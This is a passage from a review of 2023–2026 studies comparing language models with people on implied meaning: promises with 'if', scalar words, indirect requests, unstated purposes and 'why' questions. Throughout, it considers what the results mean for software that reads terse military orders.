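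Fifty items is also a small sample. The 95% intervals for recognition overlap, at about 0.46 to 0.72 for the best large model, which scored 0.60, and about 0.65 to 0.87 for people, who scored 0.78. The intervals for belief update, about 0.28 to 0.54 for the best large model and 0.58 to 0.83 for people, do not overlap. Models therefore probably do worse than people in natural conversation, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the comparison of 0.96 with 0.32 is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 resists correction.

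### Promises and offers with "if"

As the previous section described, people often strengthen "if" to "only if", especially in promises. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference alongside an opposite one. Linguists call sentences like "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" biscuit conditionals, and the hearer is supposed to infer that the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry.

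The researchers asked 25 models and 313 people the same questions in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In a typical item, Mary said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. The expected answer is no. In the pizza item, where John isn't hungry, the expected answer is yes. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for promises but only 57% for offers (biscuit conditionals), so even people found the offers uncertain.

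Most of the models applied a single rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve read conditionals as a logician would, with no implication about what happens when the condition is false. They included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the expected answer to 11% of the promises and 3% of the offers. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 got 97% of the promises and 17% of the offers right. Reasoning models did no better overall than the rest, and results hardly differed between languages.

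The scoring probably exaggerates how badly the literal models did. The researchers sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers into only true and false. Someone who takes the conditional literally would obviously reply "Mary doesn't say", and the models' scheme had no category for that. The phrase "based on what Mary says" also encourages a strict answer. The rigidity is harder to explain by scoring, because this kind of scoring problem would not make Llama 3.3 conclude that there is no pizza.

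Either rule would cause trouble with orders. A model that reads every "if" as "only if" would take "If tanks cross, open fire" to forbid firing at trucks. Few of the business students in Hilton's experiment would have inferred that from a plain instruction of the same form. The model could also take "If you run low, there is fuel at the bridge" to mean that there is no fuel there unless the unit runs low. A literal model would avoid both mistakes but would miss a restriction the commander intended, for instance in a written order to a unit about to lose contact. A commander who switched models could get a different answer about the trucks from the same order.

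Morosi and colleagues attribute the errors to a general preference for literal meaning, which others have also found. *VakyArth* (2026) reports that five models tested in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam consistently erred toward the literal meaning. But this preference doesn't explain the eight models that overused "only if", since they went beyond the literal meaning every time.

### Odd wording and the question behind it

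*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) compared models and people on several sources of implicature. The 36 items covered sarcasm, numbers, "some", and three kinds of roundabout wording, such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" where "was able to" would be usual. Twenty people averaged 92.1%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models answered every item on numbers and "some" correctly and did worst on the "had the ability" type.

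With so few items, the gap between people and GPT-4o-mini is about two answers, and Kang found no statistically significant difference between people and these two models. Two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, scored 44.4% and 55.6%, but Kang compared the probabilities they assigned to each interpretation instead of asking them to choose, so both their age and the method could have affected their scores. The roundabout items are also debatable. The expected reading of the Carolyn sentence is that she could have painted the board but didn't, and Kang concedes that it might leave open whether she did.

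Roundabout wording can change how an order is read because, by Levinson's rule, odd phrasing signals an odd situation. "Cause the truck to stop", for example, suggests doing more than raising a hand to signal the driver. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests nearly the same contrast on 188 items. When asked directly whether one sentence follows from another, Gemini Flash-Lite answered "neutral" every time and got none right. It got 41 right when asked to reason step by step, and all 188 when the prompt stated Levinson's rule. The model could evidently apply the rule but did not do so unprompted. Adding the rule to an order-reading system's instructions would be easy, but the system could then read unintended meaning into routine staff language.

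In *Expectations in implicatures*, Ginige Batlle and Rohde of the University of Edinburgh varied the question that an utterance answers. When Jeanne asks "Toby's house is tiny, right?" and Manu replies "It's small", he seems to be denying that it is tiny. If she has only asked whether he has been there, the same reply doesn't suggest that. Alongside scalar examples like this one, the researchers used roundabout descriptions, such as a haircut that looks as if someone had used "electric-powered cutting implements". They collected 840 responses from 35 people and 1,416 from 59 runs of ChatGPT 5.2.

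People's readings shifted with the question for both kinds of material. ChatGPT's readings shifted sharply for the roundabout descriptions but stayed comparatively stable for pairs like "small" and "tiny". A reader of orders needs to be sensitive to the question, because the question an "if" order answers affects how restrictive the order is. However, all 59 runs used the same model, so they show how consistent that model is but can't establish how models in general behave.

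Scalar words differ in how often they lead readers to rule out a stronger term. People reliably infer "not all" from "some", but they infer "not hot" from "warm" much less often. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 such pairs on small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models and found similar variation only for certain combinations of model and prompt. A model's high score on "some" is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle "light resistance" or "limited damage", where the writer may or may not mean to exclude something worse.

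### What extra thinking does

In ImplicatureX, thinking made the GPT models better at recognising synthetic conversational implicatures but worse at scalar ones. The proportion of conversational implicatures that GPT-5.2 recognised rose from 0.67 without thinking to 0.74 with it, while its scalar score fell from 0.80 to 0.67. GPT-5.4's scores changed in the same directions, by smaller amounts.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied this pattern directly in 40 open and seven closed models. They varied only how much each model thought before answering, and recorded whether it took "some" to mean "not all" and "or" to mean "not both". With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models read at least one of these words more literally. GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" less often at high effort than at minimal effort, by 20.6 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, the drop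 was 51.3 points.

They also interrupted the models' written reasoning at various points and forced an answer. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" in 35.8% of cases before any reasoning and in 52.0% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), but in only 1.1% by the end. In about two thirds of these reasoning texts, the model would have given this everyday reading if interrupted at some early point, but changed its answer later.

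By contrast, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, where the implied meaning depends on the situation, and none of the 14 models tested on that set did significantly worse with thinking on. Even with "some", thinking does not always make models more literal. Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 took "some" to mean "not all" more often with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did so in a yes-or-no format, but did so slightly less often when it had three options.

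"Some" is logically compatible with "all", so reading it literally is not exactly a mistake, and the tester's question therefore has a large effect. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), models judged whether sentences with "some" were true in situations where "all" was also true. When they were given no examples and not asked to reason, they never drew the "not all" inference. The large models in ImplicatureX were instead asked whether "some, but not all" was a correct interpretation, and they nearly always accepted it.

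For terse orders, thinking probably helps more than it hurts. As with indirect answers, the reader usually has to use the situation to fill in what an order leaves out, and the logic of a single word seldom matters. The exceptions could still lead to serious mistakes. If a scout reports that some of the trucks have crossed, a commander will normally assume that others are still on the far side. A model that has reasoned its way to the literal meaning would leave open whether any trucks remain there, and might not pass on the implication that some do.

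### Which models the tests cover

| Study | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | Models from BERT and GPT-2 to GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, including BLOOM, OPT, Cohere and Flan-T5 | 20 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-2, Tk-Instruct, Flan-T5, two InstructGPT-based models | 374 |
| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 90 |
| Morosi and colleagues | 25 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast | 313 |
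| Kang | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-Neo, RoBERTa | 20 |
| Ginige Batlle and Rohde | ChatGPT 5.2 | 35 |
| Kou and colleagues | 47 models, including Qwen3 to Qwen3.8, OLMo-3, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |

No published implicature test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Such results are most likely to be in *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of pragmatic inference published in November. The newer models' gains in mathematics and programming do not establish that they have closed the gap. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both with thinking on, recognition rose from 0.74 to 0.81 in synthetic conversation but went from 0.46 to 0.44 in natural conversation, a difference of one item.

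## Controlled tests of indirect requests and unstated purpose

A sergeant tells a driver, "Your lights are on." The driver takes this as a request and switches them off, but he may not know whether the sergeant is worried about the battery or about enemy drones. If the worry is the battery, he can turn the lights on again once the engine is running. If it is drones, he should leave them off and also stop his passenger from lighting a cigarette.

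Recognising a request and working out the reason for it are separate abilities. The second should matter more for reading terse orders, but there is less evidence on it.

### Hints and requests

The hinting task is a psychological test made up of short stories that each end in a hint. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 48 people and three models. A correct answer had to explain both what the speaker meant and what the speaker wanted the other person to do. GPT-4 did significantly better than the people, GPT-3.5 did about as well, and Llama 2 70B did worse. The researchers also wrote six new stories, in case the ten published ones were in the models' training data, and no model did significantly worse on the new ones.

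GPT-4 could therefore recognise everyday hints in 2023. But every story in the task ends in a hint, so a model that treated every remark as a request would not lose marks. Someone listening to a radio net also has to recognise when a remark does not imply a request.

GPT-4 showed a different weakness in the same study's test about tactless remarks. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's new curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose correctly every time. Such caution about committing to the likeliest explanation would be useful in software that reads orders if the software can ask the commander, but would otherwise be a problem.

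### The same remark with and without a request

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 Korean statements for *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* and put each into two situations, so that a model gained no advantage by reading every statement as a request. When a wife asks her husband about the weather and he says "It's nice outside", he is giving information. When she says it after he has been lying on the sofa all weekend, she is suggesting that they go out. In other pairs, the indirect version was a promise or expressed a feeling such as praise.

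The researchers asked 52 people and 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose among four descriptions of what the speaker was doing. One wrong option was always the reading that would be right in the other situation.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Solar 10.7B | 84.4% | 45.6% |
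| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 30.6% |

Apart from Claude 3 Opus, the models scored on average 31.6 percentage points lower for indirect uses than for direct ones. Most of them, when wrong, tended to pick the reading from the other situation, so they had usually understood the sentence but misjudged its purpose. Several models scored higher than people on the direct versions, as you would expect from a reader who takes most remarks literally.

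Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had almost the same overall score, 71.9% and 71.4%, but they made opposite kinds of errors. On a radio net, GPT-4 would probably miss more requests, while Claude 3 Opus would more often mistake a plain report for a request or a promise. A commander would want to know about this difference, which the overall scores don't show.

Statements that served as requests or suggestions were the hardest for both people and models. People got 72.5% of them right, Claude 3 Opus 63.3% and Mistral Large 37.5%. (The published breakdown for GPT-4 repeats Mistral Small's figures and doesn't match GPT-4's average, so it is probably a copying error.) Koo and colleagues think the difficulty lies in statements of fact. When a speaker points at an air conditioner and says "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request. When a restaurant worker tells people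 in the queue "It's sold out", the answer key counts this as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but every person and every model took it as information.

If all 52 people disagree with an answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong than they are. Items like that one lower everyone's score, so they don't explain why most models did worse than people. The point about facts still applies to orders, because much radio traffic consists of factual statements. "Two trucks at the ford" could be a report or a request for artillery. Code words such as GOGGLE and GOGGLES avoid this problem by giving the order and the report different forms.

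Four of the models also explained the speaker's intention in their own words, and human raters marked the explanations from 1 to 5. With the marks rescaled to 100, the paper's results section gives Claude 3 Opus 90.4 and Solar 86.2, though its abstract gives Claude 3 Opus 65%. The marks are generous, since an explanation that got the literal meaning right but missed the intention entirely could still earn 3 out of 5.

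Solidjonov (2026) reports a similar tendency towards literal readings in *Pragmatic Competence Without Embodiment*, which compared people with one leading model on 60 items covering implicature, speech acts and presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted). The model did worse than people overall and had particular trouble recognising indirect force. Solidjonov takes this to support the view that understanding implied meaning depends on having a body and a social life. The Korean results make that hard to accept as a full explanation, because Claude 3 Opus recognised 75% of the indirect uses and Llama 3 8B recognised 31%, though neither has a body.

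### One question, five possible meanings

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, extended the idea of changing only the situation. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, consists of everyday questions, each placed in several contexts that give it different meanings. In one item, a timid house guest asks "Don't you feel cold?" of a host who is sitting by an open window. The test-taker chooses among five things the guest might be implying:

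- You should put on a jacket.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

The correct answer is the request to close the window, but any of the other answers could be correct in another context. This deliberately prevents a model from finding the answer in the question's wording alone.

GPT-4o wrote most of the material. The researchers had it expand 30 hand-picked everyday questions to 300, then gave it a question and one of 23 intentions, such as scolding or offering. GPT-4o had to describe a situation in which someone could ask the question with that intention and state what the speaker would be implying, or decline if no such situation was plausible. For example, a father who sternly asks "Have you done your homework?" of a daughter who is gaming means that she should stop playing. A teaching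 assistant who asks his students the same question, having just noticed that he posted the wrong assignment, means that he didn't want them to do it.

Human annotators then answered the items, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 on which at least four out of five chose the same meaning. That meaning became the correct answer, even where GPT-4o had written the item to convey a different one. Arai and Ren then picked 400 hard items from the 819 for their main comparison of 12 models.

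People averaged 0.88 on the hard items. Among the models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 0.67, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.65 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.64. GPT-5 scored 0.62, the same as the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Nano came last with 0.45. Guessing would score 0.20. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its introduction names GPT-4o as the best model, with 76%. With 400 items, each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Asking the models to write an explanation before answering made little difference to most models' scores.

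The way the researchers chose the items affects both the human score of 0.88 and the model score of 0.67. They selected the hard items partly because annotators and models disagreed about them, which lowers the models' scores. On all the annotated items, GPT-4o got 82% right. The selection probably raised the human score, because an item was kept only if four of five annotators agreed, and their majority choice was the answer. If the human average comes from those same annotators, as it appears to, it could hardly have fallen below 0.80. Models probably trail people at this task, but by much less on ordinary questions than on the hard set.

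Some of the difficulty also comes from how the scenarios were written. On the hard items, annotators chose the intended meaning written by GPT-4o only 27% of the time. When GPT-4o later took the test, its answers matched the annotators' on 62% of these items, so on at least 35% it chose their answer instead of its own intended meaning. Many of these scenarios evidently didn't support their intended meaning very well.

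### Reading too much into a question

Arai and Ren describe two kinds of error that set models apart from people, one of which is reading ill intent into a remark. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. The model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently".

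The other error is giving too much weight to one detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish look, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn it down. The model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music. That interpretation fits the scene, but a listener would have to assume a lot to reach it.

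In these errors the models read too much into a remark, whereas the models in the Korean study mostly read too little. The selection of items probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the DRInQ scenarios to carry hidden meanings, and the hard set favours cases where people rejected the intended hidden meaning. Such a set will expose models that over-interpret, but it isn't evidence that over-interpretation is more common in general.

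Both errors could do damage in a command post. Suppose a tired commander needs B Company's position for a map, and the log records that he asked irritably, "Is B Company still at the bridge?" A model that gave too much weight to "irritably" could conclude that he wants the company to move. A model that took every such question literally would interpret this one correctly but would miss the order when he did mean "get them moving".

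Instructions helped the weaker models. The researchers told models to interpret speakers charitably, to ignore details that weren't clearly relevant, or to consider the literal question first and then whether the context changed it. On the full set of annotated items, GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, with the largest gains from the step-by-step instruction. The larger models hardly changed, so the instructions didn't close their remaining gap with people.

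Requests were again among the harder cases. Annotators agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning nearly 90% of the time when the question was an insult or a rhetorical comment, but less often when it was an indirect request or offer. Insults are usually obvious, whereas people often word polite requests so that the listener can easily ignore them.

### Answering the purpose behind a question

Researchers can test whether someone understands a purpose by asking a question whose best answer depends on it. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an early experiment of this kind by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who asked liquor store employees whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. If the caller first said he wanted to buy some bourbon, employees were more likely to give the actual price. If he said he had $5 to spend, they were more likely to answer only yes or no, which told him all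 he needed.

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, used questions whose literal answer is no. For example, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A helpful answer mentions the iced coffee, which requires guessing what the customer wants from an iced tea. Across 30 such scenes, 52% of people's answers offered only the best substitute, 20% offered nothing, 18% included a less suitable but similar item such as the soda, and 10% listed everything. Almost nobody offered only an unrelated item such as the wine.

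In that experiment, a model could succeed by choosing the item most like the one requested. The second experiment made this harder because it kept the same items available but changed the asker's purpose. In an invented example, somebody who wants a blanket to keep warm might accept a coat, but somebody who wants one to sit on wet grass would be better off with a plastic sheet. People changed their suggestions when the purpose changed. The table gives the share of answers in the second experiment that named only the best substitute, and the share that listed every item.

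| | Best substitute only | Every item |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3, example of the reasoning only | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3, example of a good answer only | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of both | 45% | 9% |

Without an example, GPT-3 mostly listed what was there and did not address purpose. With one sample answer, it named the best substitute more often than people did, so it must have already had most of the knowledge it needed. The order of the list also helped, because the researchers always put the best substitute first in the list they gave the models. When they showed GPT-3 the reasoning without a sample answer, it still mostly gave long lists.

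A list leaves the asker to choose, which is a minor nuisance in a café. On a crowded radio net, a list takes time that others need, and a vehicle acting on an order can't carry out every interpretation at once.

### Inferring the goal step by step

Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, returned to the café scenes with newer models and a theory of how people answer. The theory, which Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) published in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, belongs to the rational speech act family. The answerer first works backwards from the question to the goal:

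P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

The answerer then chooses a reply likely to be useful for the probable goals, taking into account how informative the reply is and how much effort it takes to say.

Suppose a patrol asks an engineer, "Is the ford open?" The ford is flooded, but there is a road bridge to the north and a footbridge nearby. The engineer thinks the patrol is equally likely to be in trucks or on foot. He thinks a patrol in trucks would ask about the ford with probability 0.6, and a patrol on foot with probability 0.2, since it could ask about the footbridge instead. Given the question, the probability that the patrol is in trucks is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, so he should probably mention the road bridge.

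The researchers compared several ways of dividing this work between GPT-4o-mini and ordinary code. In the fullest version, the language model proposed goals, questions and replies and judged how useful each reply would be, while the code combined the probabilities. This version's answers were among the closest to people's. A single prompt with a worked example of the reasoning did worse than versions that split the task into steps.

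Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, matched people's answers less closely than an even spread over the five categories would have. The researchers measured the distance between each mix of answers and people's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions match. The even spread scored 0.154, while Qwen scored 0.28 when it simply answered the question and 0.21 with the worked example. Qwen listed everything too often, much as GPT-3 had.

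Lack of knowledge about substitutes doesn't explain this. When GPT-4o-mini rated how happy a person who wanted one thing would be with another, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of 453 people, and Qwen's at 0.93. GPT-4o-mini was weaker at judging whether longer replies were true in the situation. Splitting the task also takes many model calls, and Tsvilodub and colleagues accept that the extra computation could explain some of the improvement.

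They also asked 35 people to name three goals the requester might have. About 42% of the goals concerned details of the situation, such as getting the item for a friend, and 35% were about getting the item itself. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions were plausible but stayed closer to the item and less often involved other people. The comparison was informal, but the tendency would matter for an order like "Hold the bridge". Troops often hold a bridge for somebody else, such as a convoy due to cross at dawn, and a model that plans mainly around the bridge could keep it intact while letting the enemy shell the approach road.

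A subordinate can usually also see what the commander and other units are doing. The formula can include these actions by multiplying in their probability under each goal. If the engineer hears engines and thinks the sound is nine times as likely from a patrol with trucks as from one on foot, his probability rises from 0.75 to 0.96. None of the experiments described here gave a model any actions to observe, so they don't show whether models combine an incomplete instruction with what they can see, which a drone with a camera would have to do constantly.

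### Why this and not something else

When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. The questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how listeners work out the alternative that a "why" question leaves unstated.

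The researchers wrote 15 short scenes based on five situations. In one, Frank is hot, and Sally opens the window even though the air conditioning would work better. "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why she did it when Frank was the one who was hot, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. One group of about 50 people chose which the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

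The last judgement best predicted what people thought the questioner meant, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for expectations formed before the event. Knowing that Sally had acted changed which alternatives seemed plausible, and people considered this when interpreting the question.

The researchers then put the same scenes to four models, 50 times each. Llama 3.1 70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in ten, Mistral 7B's in six and Qwen 2.5 7B's in five. Guessing would also match in five. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead predicted their own readings of the question less well than people's judgements predicted theirs. GPT-5.2's judgements explained 37% of the variation in its readings, compared with 67% for people. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models don't reliably connect their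 expectations to their interpretations.

That conclusion is reasonable for a test that made each model answer with a single letter and gave it no room to reason. GPT-5.2 might do better if it could reason first. The difference between 12 and 10 scenes is also too small to show that the older Llama model is better at this.

An order has a similar unstated alternative. "Hold the bridge" may mean to hold it rather than cross it, or rather than blow it up, and a unit that infers the wrong contrast will prepare for the wrong next step. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots "why" may need to state the contrast themselves. Doing so in an order takes only three more words, as in "hold the bridge, do not demolish."

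## What the test scores depend on

A few lines of advice sharply raised GPT-5 Nano's score on Arai and Ren's questions, and one sample answer stopped GPT-3 from listing everything the café had. Neither model had changed, so their first scores reflected the prompt as well as the model. Scores can also depend on the form of the answer and on which answer the researchers count as right. Anyone choosing software to read orders needs to know how much of the gap between models and people comes from each of these, because rewording a prompt is much easier than giving a model an ability it lacks.

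### Explaining implication to the model

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from Hu and colleagues' study. They used only the five kinds that test non-literal meaning: polite deceits, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and replies that break one of Grice's maxims. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step. A third summarised Grice's theory of implied meaning before each question and told the model to reason in line with it.

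The table compares this third prompt with whichever plain prompt worked better for each model. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Better plain prompt | With Grice's theory | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 94.0% | 51% |
| phi-4 (14B) | 78.1% | 87.7% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.7% | 79.6% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 77.1% | 25% |
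| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.2% | 66.0% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 65.6% | 9% |

The two smallest open models gained four or five points and the two 14B models gained eight to ten. GPT-4o gained six, but it had less room to improve, and the theory removed about half of its errors. The summary contained no information about the stories, so any model that improved must already have had enough information about people and situations to find the answer. That suggests the larger models had some unused ability.

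In Arai and Ren's study, by contrast, instructions helped the weaker models most. The two results are compatible if instructions work best for a model that can do the task but doesn't do so by default. GPT-5 Nano may fit that description better than an older 7B model.

Sato and colleagues also tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would work. They invented a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", under which anything said within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command. GPT-4o scored 86.9% when the prompt described this theory in full, slightly below its step-by-step score. It scored 90.0% when the prompt only named the theory, almost the same as the 90.2% it scored when the prompt only named Grice's. Grice's name therefore gave GPT-4o no special benefit, but explaining his theory added about four points.

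Part of that explanation tells the model to look for a further meaning whenever the literal words seem to break a maxim. This advice suits a test of non-literal remarks better than a radio net full of plain reports. Even within this test, the advice lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on polite deceits from 82% to 72%. On indirect requests, which matter more for orders, it raised Qwen 2.5 14B's score from 78% to 90% and GPT-4o's from 93% to 95%. Before anyone uses the prompt in a command system, it should be tested on a set like the Korean one, where half of the remarks have no hidden purpose.

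Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, gave models more direct help. They wrote 30 messages that each implied a wish for information, a wish for guidance, or a feeling. For half of the replies, they gave the model a short definition of the kind of message it was answering. In the main experiment, 84 people rated replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and quality. Replies written with the definition scored higher on both. For messages that implied a wish for guidance, the difference was 0.25 points for relevance and 0.40 for quality.

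The benefit did not differ reliably between models, although they ranged from 7B models to GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Sato and colleagues, because Hota and Jokinen's prompt stated what kind of response the user wanted, so the models didn't have to infer it. In a separate experiment, models had to identify the kind of message themselves. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 messages and GPT-3.5 on only ten. A headquarters could give the same kind of help by labelling each message as an order, a report or a question, so that the software would not have to recognise the message's force.

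### How much comes from training

Ruis and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text did little better than guessing about implied answers, which suggested that the ability came from later training on instructions. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, reran the test on newer models at the same stage of training and got much better results. OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5% and Qwen3 0.6B scored 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3, which is nearly 300 times as large as Qwen3 0.6B. All of these scores were below the human average.

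Some of this improvement may have come from the newer models seeing the test during training, since it had been public for years. Instruction training can't be the only source of the ability.

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues built a dataset called ALTPRAG, in which each item has two possible replies to the same remark. In one item, a colleague who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" either admits to slacking off lately and needing to catch up, or replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of them and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and reference explanations, and the researchers kept the 650 of 1,298 items that all three annotators approved. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of ten.

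The researchers tested several models after each of three stages of training. After the first stage, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Scores rose after instruction training and generally reached 8 or more after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 rated the instruction-trained OLMo-2 7B above the first-stage version 73% of the time, and the final version above the instruction-trained one 80% of the time.

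OLMo-2 32B didn't follow this pattern. Its instruction-trained version lost to the earlier version, 43% to 57%, and to the final version, 8% to 92%. GPT-4.1 was probably judging partly how well each version wrote its explanation, which later training improves whether or not it improves understanding. That seems more likely than the model losing some of its understanding of sarcasm in the second stage and regaining it in the third. Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but they could also have been responding to the quality of the writing.

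The amount of text in the first stage of training also seems to matter. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while OLMo-2 7B, with four times the parameters but only 4 trillion tokens, averaged 6.13. The two families differ in other ways, so this comparison is at most suggestive. If training on more conversation makes a model better at conversation, a model trained on little military radio traffic may have less untapped ability in that area for a prompt to bring out.

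### Judging a reply and producing one

Most implicature tests ask a model to pick or judge an interpretation, but software that receives an order must produce a plan or a reply. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared models' ability to judge and to produce on the same items and found the two only weakly aligned. They tested presupposition and simple deduction, not implicature, so the result applies to implied meaning only by analogy.

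One task used German prompts that relied on a false assumption, as "How old is the current king of France?" does. A good reply to that question points out that France has no king. On one set of prompts, Mistral 7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own replies, but labelled just over 30% of replies correctly when it acted as the judge. The judge chose from three labels, so random guessing would have scored 33%, and the result gives no reason to think Mistral 7B was any good at judging.

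The second task is better evidence because models had two options in both halves. They either chose between two words, such as "the" and "a", to complete a sentence, or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Qwen3 14B was 56 percentage points more accurate when judging than when choosing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly, and for all of those it judged wrongly.

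In the deduction task, GPT-5 had a perfect score in both roles, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge. That score is almost no evidence about Claude's logic, because the researchers' program could read only the 5% of its answers that followed the required format. A drone controller would also fail if it couldn't read the model's output, but the remedy would be different from the one for faulty logic.

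Orders also contain unstated assumptions. "Hold the second bridge" presupposes that there are two. A model might correctly answer that the map shows only one bridge, yet still plan a route to the second when it receives the order. A multiple-choice test would miss that failure. The results for GPT-5 suggest that the problem may be smaller in stronger models, and that a judging test can underrate those models.

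### Matching people's answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also give human-like answers without human-like reasoning. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people and four models sentences such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", and asked them to rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack has a wetsuit. The models also wrote out their reasoning. A Claude Haiku model then graded that reasoning using more than 50 yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory.

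The two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, produced the sentence rankings closest to people's but met only about 40% of the checklist. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash met more than 60%, but GPT-5's ranking did not correlate significantly with people's. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models were matching surface patterns. They also accept that the larger models may be better at writing out reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the rating.

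Qwen's ranking came closest to people's, but the correlation was still weak at 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. The participants gave only ratings, so nobody knows how a typical participant's reasoning would have scored on the checklist.

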